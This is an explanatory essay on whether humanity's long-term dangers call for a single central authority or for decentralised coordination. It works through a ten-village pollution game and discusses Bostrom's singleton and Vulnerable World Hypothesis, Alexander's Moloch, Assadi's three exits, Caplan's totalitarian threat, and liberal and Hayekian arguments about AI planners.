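# Central control or decentralised coordination: the choice, and how thinking about the distant future affects it

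## Ways to coordinate, and what each costs

People, firms and states often face dangers that none of them can prevent alone, such as overfishing, pollution, epidemics and arms races. They can give one body the authority to decide for everyone, or they can make agreements and rules among themselves while each keeps its own power to decide. Political philosophers have argued over that choice for centuries. It also matters to writers on humanity's long-term future, because some of the disasters they worry about would leave nobody to try again.

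The choice between central control and decentralised coordination comes up at every scale. In *Monocentrism vs. Polycentrism*, the political philosopher David Thunder asks whether an international authority such as the World Health Organization should closely coordinate the response to a pandemic, and whether the environment needs a global regulator or local initiative. He thinks people's answers usually rest on an unstated assumption about where social order comes from.

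### Ten villages and a lake

Ten villages share a lake. A village that dumps its waste in the lake saves 3 units a year by not carting it away, but does 1 unit of damage to each of the ten villages, including itself. Dumping therefore leaves it 2 units better off, whatever the other nine do, because the harm from their waste is the same whether or not it dumps too.

If all ten villages reason like this, each saves 3 but suffers 10 in harm, and so ends at minus 7. If they had all held back, each would have ended at 0.

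| Villages that dump | Result for each village that holds back | Result for each village that dumps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 5 | −5 | −2 |
| 9 | −9 | −6 |
| 10 | – | −7 |

Game theorists call this structure a many-party prisoner's dilemma. The table meets each condition of the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*. Each village does better by dumping, whatever the others do, yet every village prefers a lake that all protect to one that all pollute. A lone dumper gets the best result (2), and a village that holds back alone gets the worst (minus 9).

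The same entry uses "coordination problem" only for cases where people share an aim but lack information, such as two friends who agree to meet at the cathedral in a town with two cathedrals. When interests conflict, as in the lake example, it uses "collective action problem". Writers on global dangers often use "coordination problem" for both, meaning any situation in which the parties would all prefer a joint result that their separate choices fail to produce.

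The damage a dumping village does to its neighbours is an externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who did not choose it. One village's waste does 9 in total damage to the other nine villages and 1 to the dumper, who considers only the 1 when deciding whether to dump. *The Essential Ronald Coase* (2023), a Fraser Institute guide to the economist's work, gives a more realistic example, in which a paper company's waste takes oxygen out of a river. Other people bear the harm through poorer fishing, less pleasant kayaking and extra water treatment, while the company and its customers pay nothing for it.

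Clean water in the lake is a public good. By the usual definition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, one person's enjoyment of a public good leaves as much for everybody else, and nobody can stop others from enjoying it. Economists call the fish a common-pool resource, because it is also hard to keep people away from them, but a fish caught by one village is no longer available to the others. Public goods also raise a problem for freedom, because nobody can opt out of them. All ten villages get the same level of cleanliness, including those that would have paid for more and those that would have settled for less.

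If the number of villages dumping into the lake falls from ten to none, every village's payoff rises from minus 7 to 0. This is a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. The puzzle is that no village acting alone has a reason to bring it about, even though the improvement is large and obvious.

### An inspector, an agreement, or neither

If the villages do nothing, the predicted result is minus 7, but real people usually do somewhat better. In a standard experiment, ten students each receive €10 and decide in private how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among them. If everyone pays in everything, each student leaves with €20. A student who keeps the €10 while the other nine pay in everything leaves with €28, so a purely selfish player contributes nothing. Groups typically contribute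 40 to 60 per cent of the best possible total, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Contributions fall over repeated rounds, though never to zero, and rise when players can talk face to face. Villages with a waste problem may behave differently from students with €10, but the pattern suggests that goodwill would slow the ruin of the lake without stopping it.

An inspector with power over all ten villages could forbid dumping and fine offenders. To deter dumping, the expected fine must exceed the gain of 2. If the inspector catches half of the offenders, the fine must exceed 4; if only one in ten, it must exceed 20. Suppose the inspector and a boat cost the villages 5 a year, or 0.5 each. Every village then ends at minus 0.5, which is much better than minus 7 but still worse than 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's free-rider entry describes penalties as a way of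 exchanging a bad free-rider problem for a more tolerable one, since the group now spends resources on watching and punishing that it could save if everyone held back voluntarily. There is also a risk that an inspector with enough power to fine any village for dumping may be able to fine it for other things.

The villages could also sign an agreement and police it themselves. They would take turns watching the shore, and if one village cheated, the others would close their markets to it or start dumping again. The threat can work because the villages will still be neighbours next year. A village that cheats gains 2 once, but if the agreement then collapses, it is 7 worse off in every later year.

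Such an agreement is weakest against a village that never signs. With seven villages holding back and three dumping, the seven stand at minus 3 and the three at 0. The seven still do much better than minus 7, so they have a reason to carry on, and the three benefit from letting them. The problem gets harder as the number of parties grows. David Hume, in a passage of 1739–40 quoted in the free-rider entry, observed that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow, because each sees that the whole project fails if he doesn't do his part, but that among a thousand, each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

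### A village with more at stake

Suppose one of the ten villages has a tannery, so dumping is worth 12 to it instead of 3. Its waste still does 10 in total damage, so the villages together would be 2 better off if it alone dumped than under a flat ban.

A bargain captures the gain that the ban gives up. The tannery village pays each of the other nine villages 1 to cover the damage they suffer. It takes in 12, pays out 9, bears damage of 1 itself and keeps 2. Nobody is worse off than under the ban. If it paid each village 1.1 instead, the nine would also come out slightly ahead, and it would still keep 1.1.

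Without the payment, the total still rises by 2, but nine villages lose 1 each. Economists call that a Hicks-Kaldor improvement, because the winners could compensate the losers and still be ahead. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this is little consolation to losers who never receive the money, and few real policies leave nobody worse off. Once there is a tannery, even the flat ban leaves one village worse off. In the free-for-all the tannery village stood at 2, because it gained 12 and suffered 10, and the ban takes it down to 0. The bargain leaves it at 2 and lifts the other nine from minus 7 to 0.

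Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that parties would find deals of this kind by themselves if there were no transaction costs, but that in practice these costs are usually too high. They are the costs of finding partners, learning the facts, bargaining, and checking that everyone keeps the deal. Ammann (2026), in *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, an essay written with the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, adds the cost of deliberation, the work of finding out what one wants. At the lake, somebody has to measure what the tannery's waste does to the water. The people of each village have to agree on what they would accept, and all ten villages have to agree on a price. Then somebody has to check that the tannery dumps no more than it paid for.

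The gain is only 2, so if each of the nine payments costs more than about 0.22 to arrange, the tannery village does better to leave things as they are. One stubborn neighbour can also prevent the deal. A village that knows it is the last to sign can demand nearly the whole gain, and if two villages try this at once, the talks probably fail.

The inspector could recover the lost gain without giving up central control by replacing the ban with a charge of 9 for dumping and giving the money to the other nine villages. Ordinary villages would not dump, because they would save only 3, while the tannery village would pay and carry on. The inspector would need to know how much harm dumping does, but not what it is worth to each village. This matters because every village would have a reason to claim it had a tannery. Apart from the inspector's wages, everyone would end up where the bargain would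 have left them. But the nine villages would lose the power they had under the bargain to refuse 1 as too little, which a village that holds the lake sacred, for example, might want to do.

### Centralisation, agreement and competition

Centralisation means giving one body final authority over a matter and the power to enforce its decisions on everyone. Decentralised coordination means that the parties align their actions through agreements, prices, norms or shared rules, while each keeps the power to decide for itself. In uncoordinated competition, the parties act on their own incentives and nothing aligns their actions.

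People easily confuse decentralised coordination with uncoordinated competition, and this leads to many bad arguments. Thunder takes the philosopher Thomas Hobbes as a leading representative of the view that order needs a single source. Hobbes argued that communities without a powerful public authority soon fall into insecurity and anarchy. This is an argument against having no coordination. Justifying a single ruler takes a further argument, because villages that keep an agreement avoid anarchy without one. Admirers of the agreement can make the opposite mistake, forgetting the nights spent watching the shore or the three villages that never signed.

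Ammann describes a failure at each extreme of centralisation and decentralisation. In unilateral domination, one actor or a close coalition gains enough power to impose its goals on everyone else. In competitive erosion, nobody is in control, and competition gradually wears away whatever people value that does not help them compete. She is seriously worried about both and finds the balance between them surprisingly delicate.

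Centralisation comes in degrees. The inspector's remit might cover waste alone, or fishing, roads and taxes as well. The inspector might set a limit and let each village decide how to meet it, or tell each village what to do every morning. It also matters a good deal whether the villages can dismiss the inspector. Hobbes wanted a sovereign with undivided and unlimited power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that political scientists have largely resisted that part of his theory, because unlimited power includes the power to persecute opponents and so raises the stakes in any contest over who holds it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a world a "singleton" if it has a single highest-level decision-making agency able to solve its major coordination problems.

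One system can be central in some respects and dispersed in others. *Decentralisation* (Bodó, Brekke and Hoepman, 2021) gives the example of a cryptocurrency that runs on many separate computers while its wealth becomes concentrated among a few holders. It also explains that central bodies keep emerging because they lower transaction costs, enforce rules, correct failures and spare ordinary members the work of taking part. Ten villages that deal with each other in pairs have 45 relationships to maintain, while an inspector who deals with each village has ten. Among 190 states, there are nearly 18,000 pairs.

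Whether that work is worth doing depends on what people fear. Bodó and colleagues point to Tor, a network that protects its users' privacy by routing their messages through many computers, which makes it slow. Most people accept less privacy in exchange for a faster connection. Dissidents and journalists with sources to protect put up with the delay because the failure of a central operator could be disastrous for them.

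### Autonomy and the safety-autonomy frontier

Autonomy is the power of a person, group or state to choose its own ends and actions, including the power to refuse. For a person, it covers choices such as what work to do, what to believe and where to live. A village has autonomy when its assembly decides whether to join an agreement. A state's autonomy is close to what diplomats call sovereignty, and includes the power to stay out of a treaty that everyone else has signed.

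More autonomy for a group can mean less for the people in it. If a village answers to no inspector, its headman may bully the one family that complains about the tannery, and that family might welcome an outside authority. The absence of rules also leaves some choices unavailable. In the free-for-all, every village may dump in the lake, and no village can keep the lake clean on its own. A village that signs the agreement gives up an option too, but it does so voluntarily.

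The safety-autonomy frontier is a curve showing the most safety that people could attain at each level of autonomy with present institutions and technology. If the only way to catch someone dumping in the lake is to search barns and carts, the villages can accept many searches and have a clean lake, or allow few and have a dirtier one. Choosing between these options moves the villages along the curve, trading autonomy for safety or the reverse.

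Then somebody invents a cheap dye that shows whose drain the waste came from. The villages can now keep the lake as clean as before with no searches, or make it cleaner with as many searches as before. The curve has moved outward, so they can have more safety and more freedom. The curve can also move inward. If the tannery starts using a chemical so poisonous that a single load kills every fish, the same searches provide less safety than they did, and an agreement that nine villages out of ten respect does very little to protect the lake. Villages that run their searches badly are inside the curve, and could gain both safety and freedom without any invention by running them properly.

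Economists can define the curve formally, but even as a picture it needs care, because neither safety nor autonomy is a single quantity. A new tool may also strengthen whoever controls it. For example, the dye that lets neighbours check on one another would work equally well for a tyrannical inspector.

The dispute over central control and humanity's future depends on two questions about this curve. The first is why reasoning about the distant future so often leads people towards the end where one body decides. The size of the stakes may justify that choice, or distance may distort their judgement, as the economist Robin Hanson suspects when he contrasts detailed "near" thinking with abstract, idealistic "far" thinking. Such reasoning does not always lead there. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* tentatively argues for spreading power fairly widely while making it easier for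 people to jointly fund things they value on moral grounds, such as an end to factory farming. The second question is whether the curve can be moved. If better institutions and technology can push it outward far enough, people could have the safety that draws them to a central authority and keep most of the freedom they would otherwise give up. If they cannot, any gain in safety beyond the curve's present limit has to reduce somebody's power to refuse.

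## The case for a single centre of decision

Supporters of a single centre of decision start from two facts. Humanity as a whole cannot bring in an outside inspector, as ten villages with a polluted lake could, and some of the disasters it could bring on itself would be permanent. Nick Bostrom has done much to develop their case, although he does not recommend a world state.

### What counts as a singleton

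A singleton, as defined in *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), has an agency at the top that can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. The agency can also control the main features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

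A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine so powerful that nobody could thwart its plans. Bostrom would even count a moral code, if everybody followed it and it was strict enough to coordinate behaviour across the world. Such a code could spread by telling its followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders, because outsiders would have a reason to join once enough people followed it and could spot cheats. In an earlier post to a mailing list, Bostrom (1998) explained that a singleton could contain a great variety of people pursuing their own aims, as a liberal democracy does, so it need not have a single mind.

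This definition is broad enough to cover some decentralised coordination as well as centralisation. If a self-enforcing code kept the peace, nobody would need final authority over anybody else. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, so showing that humanity needs this ability is not enough to show that it needs a world government.

Bostrom thinks a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve some problems, such as arms races with weapons that could cause extinction, or a race to colonise space that would use up resources in the rush to claim them. One state or small group might also gain a decisive lead in some technology and use it to harm or dispossess everybody else. If a singleton (a single centre of decision) already existed, it could share the technology's benefits more fairly. He also worries that evolution might lead to a world that almost everyone today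 would find horrible.

He also thinks that intelligent life from Earth will, more likely than not, eventually form a singleton. People once lived in bands of hunter-gatherers, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and they now also have regional alliances and international bodies. This is a forecast rather than a recommendation, since he says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral.

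### Competition and the loss of what people value

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) challenges the assumption that evolution, having produced creatures who love and make music, will go on producing things worth having. He imagines a future in which people have uploaded their minds to computers and can copy and edit them. Buying a standard module for a mental task becomes cheaper than doing the task oneself. Eventually modules do everything, and the economy thrives even though nobody in it is conscious.

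In a second scenario, conscious minds survive but lose their taste for humour, games, art and dancing. Bostrom suggests that people enjoy these activities partly because they once displayed health and ability. If such displays no longer brought an advantage, minds that worked all the time would multiply faster than minds that made time for leisure.

A country could try to protect the second sort of mind with taxes and subsidies, but the policy would slow its growth, and less scrupulous rivals would overtake it. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control the direction of evolution. It could keep competition but change which traits win, for example by taxing minds that do nothing but work and copy themselves.

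The writer Scott Alexander illustrated the same fear in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He takes the name of Moloch, a god of child sacrifice, from Allen Ginsberg's poem about modern civilisation, and uses it for any competition in which people gain an edge by giving up something they value, their rivals have to follow, and everyone ends up level again without the thing they gave up. In one of his examples, rats on an island with plenty of food have time to make art until the population grows and food runs short. Rats that give up art to look for food then leave more offspring, and after some generations no rat makes art, though none of them wanted that.

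Alexander argues that from outside such a system, which he calls the god's-eye view, it is obvious that everyone should stop together. But each competitor inside it sees only that stopping alone means ruin. His remedy is to put a single authority in charge, like a gardener who decides what may grow in a garden.

Alexander takes seriously the idea that a monarch could be this gardener, because a monarch who has already won every competition has no reason to sacrifice anything more to win. But the subjects would depend on the whims of one person, who might be a Stalin, and he calls the choice between tyranny and failed coordination a hard trade-off. He may be too generous to monarchs, who have to keep generals and officials loyal and can lose their thrones to rivals. Competitors abroad would also press on even a well-run country until it joined the competition or collapsed.

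The gardener he hopes for is a superintelligent machine that shares human values and can suppress every competitor. His answer is this drastic because he expects technology to weaken most of what now contains the damage, such as spare resources, the limits of the human body, and businesses' need to keep workers and customers satisfied. His hope depends on the machine having the right values, since nobody could correct it afterwards.

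The blog post *slaying alexanders moloch* replies that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume wholly selfish behaviour. According to the post, lowering the assumed selfishness from 100 to 95 per cent would largely be enough for niceness to win. The experiments in which students pay into a common pot give this some support, since people contribute more than selfish players would. The reply is weaker against the story of the rats, because generous rats would still disappear if their generosity left them with fewer offspring, however many of them there were at the start.

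### Assadi's three exits

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi states the fear more precisely. He defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The test is whether the leading actors would have chosen that future before the competition began, if they could have, so an evolutionary future need not be bad.

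His historical model is the rise of agriculture. Farming produced more food per area of land than hunting and gathering, so farmers had larger populations and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years they displaced nearly all the foragers, even though early farmers were sicker and worse fed. In an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he admits that no memoirs survive from reluctant farmers, but he thinks the account is plausible enough to worry that something similar could happen again.

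In the interview with Hear This Idea, Assadi argues that people and countries are free to ignore competitive pressure only while economies grow faster than populations. This would explain apparent counterexamples to his view, such as the many people who choose to have no children and the many countries that restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer, without obvious punishment. Growth must slow if there is a best way of doing each task under the laws of physics and people come close to finding it. Population could meanwhile rise very quickly if it included digital minds, which are easy to copy. Most people would then have little to spare for anything that did not help them survive. He regards all of this as speculative.

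Assadi sees three conditions that could stop competition from deciding the future:

- A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that nobody wants to see spread. He uses Max Weber's definition of a government, a body that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate force.
- Under strong multilateral coordination, states or other groups could prevent the same practices by agreement.
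- With a strong defensive advantage, a community could ignore its competitors because none of them could overrun it.

Only the first of these exits needs a world government. His example of the second is the international campaign against ozone-damaging chemicals. His example of the third is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, where foragers kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe may protect whole groups of galaxies in the same way.

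If none of the three exists, Assadi finds it hard to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future. This gives a lower bound on its probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He gives no numbers, so these are only illustrative. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that no world government forms. If none does, there is a 60 per cent chance that coordination also fails, and if both are missing, a 50 per cent chance that defence is too weak. The lower bound is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21 per cent. The probability could be higher, because a world government might form but fail to use its power, or might break up. Even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time Earth can support life.

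An optimist could get the bound down to 1 per cent by being 99 per cent sure that one particular exit will open. If the three chances were equal, the optimist would have to think each exit about 78 per cent likely to open when the earlier ones had not. The bound no longer holds if a critic finds a fourth exit, because the multiplication works only for a complete list.

In the illustration, raising the chance of strong coordination from 40 to 70 per cent would halve the bound to 10.5 per cent. Raising the chance of world government from 30 to 65 per cent would have the same effect. The fear of competition therefore supports a centre only as far as a centre is easier to build, or more reliable, than the other ways out of competition. Assadi suggests in a footnote that promoting multilateral coordination may be more promising.

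The route to a world government matters as well. National elites might hand over power willingly and gradually, or one country might conquer the rest after a period of rapid economic growth. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent. A similar acceleration might take a country from 15 per cent to about 95 per cent. If that country then ruled the world, its leaders would have chosen the future, but few of the people they ruled would have.

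### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Competition needs many participants, but Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) describes a danger that could come from a handful of people. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones do a mixture of good and harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom puts down to luck rather than careful policy. Nobody knows how to put a ball back, since that would mean uninventing a technology.

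He asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. In reality they need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. If a bomb had needed only glass, metal and a battery, any angry or deluded person could have destroyed a city, and governments could hardly have banned such common materials. Before 1933 or so, nobody could have known whether nuclear weapons would be easy or hard to make.

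The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half lasting more than ten years.

The default condition has three features. First, states cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to prevent an individual or small group from doing something that nearly everybody condemns. Second, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake. Third, people have a wide range of motives. Many follow their own interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly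 for it.

He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few people bring it about | Nuclear weapons that anyone can make at home |
| 2a | Powerful states can devastate the world and have an incentive to do so | A nuclear first strike that would safely disarm the enemy |
| 2b | Very many people each do a little harm, and the total is devastating | A climate far more sensitive to emissions than the real one |
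| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people set it off by accident | A physics experiment that destroys the Earth |

The lake is a small-scale example of type 2b. Type 1 differs because it can arise even when ordinary people have no bad incentives, and an agreement that almost everyone keeps does not protect against it.

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world stable. The first is to restrict technological development. Stopping it altogether would be very harmful and hard to enforce. Slowing the most dangerous inventions and speeding up protective ones is more realistic, though it might not be enough. The second is to change the range of human motives, which would have to succeed almost completely if mass destruction were easy to cause. For example, if one person in a million belonged to the apocalyptic residual, a world of 8 billion people would contain 8,000 of them,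 and a programme that reformed 99 per cent would leave 80.

His other two remedies lead towards central control. Extremely effective preventive policing would let states stop a dangerous act before anyone completed it. Effective global governance would let the world settle disputes and enforce restraint even when powerful states objected. Policing mainly addresses the lone attacker, and governance the first strike. Some dangers would require both, because an attacker in a country that refused to police its territory could harm everybody else.

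Bostrom illustrates such policing with a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a device around the neck with the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". Its cameras and microphones send encrypted recordings to computers. When the software detects suspicious activity, it passes the recording to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send help. Bostrom estimates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world output. He adds that it might even save money by reducing ordinary crime.

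The price leaves out most of what critics would object to, such as the loss of privacy, false accusations, and the use of the recordings against political opponents. The tag lets people choose a point very near the high-safety, low-autonomy end of the safety-autonomy frontier, which they might never have been able to do with human police alone.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. If it is true, he thinks, people have a reason to favour stronger policing and global governance, though other reasons could outweigh it, including the danger that a despot would use the same powers. He also discusses smaller measures, such as keeping dangerous materials and information away from people likely to misuse them.

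### How small risks add up

A distant time horizon strengthens the case for a centre because small yearly risks accumulate. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 actors, such as laboratories or small groups with dangerous equipment, each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. Over a century, there are a million chances for a catastrophe to happen. The probability that none happens is 0.999999 to the power of one million, or about 37 per cent, so the probability of at least one is about 63 per cent.

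Now suppose that voluntary agreements cut each actor's risk by 90 per cent, while a central authority could cut it by 99 per cent. The authority might itself cause a catastrophe, through tyranny or a mistake, and the last row of the table includes a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of this.

| Arrangement | Chance of catastrophe in 100 years | In 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| No measures | 63% | Over 99.9% |
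| Voluntary measures that stop 90% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Centre that stops 99% and never goes wrong | 1% | 9.5% |
| The same centre, with a 0.1% yearly risk of its own | 10.4% | 67% |

The first three rows show why central control appeals to people who think in centuries. An agreement that looks effective over one lifetime only postpones the disaster over ten lifetimes. The last row shows how easily the centre can lose this advantage. It removes nearly all of the danger from other actors, but its own small risk of going wrong also compounds. With these figures, it beats the voluntary measures only if that risk is below about 0.09 per cent a year, or roughly one in 1,100. No world government has ever existed, so we cannot estimate this risk from past cases.

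The calculation assumes that the actors' risks are independent, but real risks often share a cause. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the dangerous technology works for everyone, which doubles each actor's original risk, and a 50 per cent chance that it works for no one, which removes the risk. The average risk per actor is unchanged, but the chance of catastrophe in a century falls from 63 to about 43 per cent, because the danger is concentrated in the cases where the technology works. Shared causes can also undermine the safeguards. A war that broke every voluntary agreement at once would do more harm than the steady 90 per cent implies, and a single fault could disable a centre's safeguards everywhere.

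The assumption of constant risk matters even more. If the yearly risk without any measures halved every ten years, the total risk over a century would be about 18 per cent instead of 63. If it doubled every ten years, the total would pass 95 per cent within fifty years. Bostrom's urn gives a reason to expect sudden increases, while better defensive technology could bring decreases. The risk from a centre itself may also change, for instance when a trusted founder dies or when officials learn how to escape scrutiny. The table also treats a deadly epidemic and a world tyranny as the same kind of event, although people could recover from some catastrophes and not from others.

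### Caplan's objection

*The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), by the economist Bryan Caplan, concentrates on the danger in the table's last row. Caplan wrote it for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom helped to edit. He argues that the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century had little to fear from revolts by their subjects. Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war. The Soviet Union and China changed after Stalin and Mao died and less zealous leaders took over. Those leaders could see that freer countries were richer, and had to worry about falling behind.

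A totalitarian world government would escape this pressure. In a passage Assadi quotes, Caplan points out that its elites would have no direct evidence of a better way to live. They could let science and the economy stagnate without losing ground to anyone. Stagnation might even help them, because "Avoid all change" is easier to follow than a rule that requires them to work out which changes are dangerous.

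Caplan also guesses that there is a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His guess is 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25 per cent, or 250 times as high, if it falls to one. New technology could make this outcome more likely by solving the problem of succession. Assadi mentions that life extension might help humanity choose its future, since leaders could stay in office indefinitely, but it would also let a tyrant do so and could contribute to lock-in.

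Bostrom had recognised much of this three years earlier. He wrote that when a single state goes bad, others may overtake it or invade it, its people may emigrate, and its reformers can copy happier neighbours. None of these remedies works against a bad singleton, because there are no independent states outside it. Robin Hanson separately worries that a world government without competitors would slowly decay.

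The 2005 paper also offers a partial answer. Bostrom warns against assuming that every singleton would have the faults of a large bureaucracy. Its inhabitants might elect its leaders. It might do little more than guarantee security in the background, and it might deliberately keep a variety of societies so that people could still compare ways of life. These arrangements would make a good centre less likely to turn bad, but they would protect people less once it had, because a ruler who controlled the only army could cancel the elections and abolish the variety.

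Another answer is to compare risks. Assadi agrees that people should think very carefully before trying to create a world government, but he notes that such a government could also reduce the dangers Bostrom describes. Caplan's own figures do not necessarily rule it out. If his 25 per cent were spread evenly over a thousand years, it would come to about 0.03 per cent a year, below the break-even rate of 0.09 per cent in the invented example. But the yearly risk under a world government could be a good deal higher, because his figure leaves out every tyranny that lasts less than a thousand years, and because a world government that formed late in the period would have fewer years in which to go wrong.

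The comparison also depends on how bad each outcome would be. Civilisation might rebuild after losing 15 per cent of humanity, a loss large enough to count as devastation under Bostrom's definition. Caplan suggests that permanent totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. Anyone who agrees with him would need a much safer centre than the break-even rate implies.

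## The case for many centres

Defenders of many centres want to keep the outside rivals and refuges that a world government would remove. They favour polycentric governance, in which many bodies make decisions at different levels with overlapping remits, and none commands all the others.

Advocates of many centres disagree about what would make decentralisation work. Liberals rely on markets and elections. Thinkers from Immanuel Kant to the political scientist Daniel Deudney rely on powers that hold one another in check. Robin Hanson relies on competition, because a badly run society loses ground to its rivals.

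### Markets and elections in the far future

In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib defend liberalism, which they define as free markets together with a democratic government that corrects the markets' failures. They would keep both even in a civilisation of humans and AIs spread over countless planets. Government would be federated in layers, with wider layers imposing fewer requirements. Some planets might govern themselves almost independently, while large regions might agree on a few constitutional rules for keeping the peace.

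Goldstein and Salib ask which institutions are most likely to lead to good outcomes, whatever those turn out to be, whereas many writers on the distant future begin with the outcome they want. They take the textbook arguments for markets and democracy and check whether each would survive advanced AI, the settlement of space and very rapid growth. The argument that voters pool their information becomes much weaker, since better technology should make individual forecasts accurate without pooling. They think most of the other arguments still hold and several get stronger.

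One of the stronger arguments for many centres is that elections correct errors. On this view, voters need only notice that things are going badly and remove the government, and the losers leave office peacefully because they may win next time. Critics of democracy argue that voters will choose badly, because a single vote almost never decides anything and so voters have little reason to study policy. That matters much less if voters only have to judge results. Error correction could matter more in the far future, when leaders will face less familiar choices and a long-lived dictator could keep a bad policy going for longer than any dictator can now. But elections can only correct mistakes that people notice and survive, so they would not help against a technology that destroyed civilisation within one term of office.

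The argument about public goods comes from selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues developed. It assumes that leaders want to stay in power, which requires the loyalty of a "winning coalition", a group of supporters just large enough to keep them there. Suppose a leader has 100 units of money to spend in a country of 1,000 people. The leader can divide it among the coalition or spend it on clean water worth 0.5 units to each resident.

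| Supporters the leader needs | What each gets from a share of the money | What each gets from the water |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 501 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The water is worth 500 in total, five times what it costs, but a leader who needs only ten supporters does better to give them the cash. If the leader needs more than 200 supporters, providing the water is the cheaper way to stay in office. Elected leaders, who need many supporters, therefore have a reason to provide public goods even if they care only about power.

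Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why this logic should fail in the far future. But it only explains how leaders behave while they depend on a large coalition, not why that dependence would last. In Forethought's *Liberalism Forever* podcast, the two discuss how AI could make autocracy more competitive. A ruler with loyal AI officials and soldiers might not need a human coalition.

### Hayek and the AI planner

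Another liberal argument is that no planning board could ever have the information it needs to run an economy efficiently. Friedrich Hayek made this argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He was answering the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who held in the 1930s and early 1940s that a board with enough information could do so by setting prices and production targets. Much of the information concerns particular times and places, such as which lorry is about to travel half empty or which warehouse has spare stock. Much of it is also tacit, meaning that people use it without being able to put it into words.

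Prices let people act on knowledge they do not have. When a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without having to hear about the mine.

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens this case. They model a headquarters and two local managers, such as the managers of two cafés in a chain. No contract can cover everything a manager might do to improve a café, so the managers' effort depends on what they expect to gain. Those gains depend partly on who owns the café, because a manager who owns it still has the café if talks with headquarters break down.

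When knowledge is easy to transfer, the comparison depends on two numbers. λ is the factor by which running both cafés together multiplies the return on a manager's effort. α, which lies between 0 and 1, is the share of the return that a manager could get without headquarters. Leaving out a part that is the same either way, the manager's incentive is proportional to λ if headquarters owns the cafés and to 1 + 3α if the managers do. Headquarters has at least as much reason to make an effort when it is the owner. Central ownership is therefore sure to produce more when

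λ > 1 + 3α

If managers could get a fifth of the return by themselves, α is 0.2, and joint running has to raise the return by more than 60 per cent. Below that level, central ownership might still be better if headquarters' efforts matter enough.

The result reverses if each café is worthless without knowledge that its manager cannot pass on. Owning the cafés then gives headquarters no extra reason to make an effort and takes away the managers' fallback, so local ownership always produces more. Hayek's conclusion therefore also follows from incentives.

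According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, AI lets headquarters copy that knowledge. Software can digitise old records, learn an expert's habits from recordings of their work, and find patterns that no person could list. It can also process far more information than a human executive can. Once the knowledge can be transferred, the comparison of λ with 1 + 3α applies again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they think the early evidence largely fits. One of their examples is Walmart, which can use detailed sales data to learn things that a local shopkeeper once knew better than a distant executive.

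Goldstein and Salib answer this kind of challenge by distinguishing between aggregating knowledge and eliciting it. AI may well help a planner combine what people have already revealed. But people reveal much of what they know only by choosing among real goods at real prices. Each entry in Walmart's data, for example, records what a customer decided to buy at a given price. Hayek took a stronger view in 1968, arguing that some of this knowledge does not exist until people choose.

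The reply is a better argument for choice and prices than for having many owners. Lange's planning board would also have set prices, and it could have watched what people bought. But it would have had no rival offering products it had not thought of. The reply would also be much weaker if AI could read people's preferences directly, a possibility raised on the Forethought podcast.

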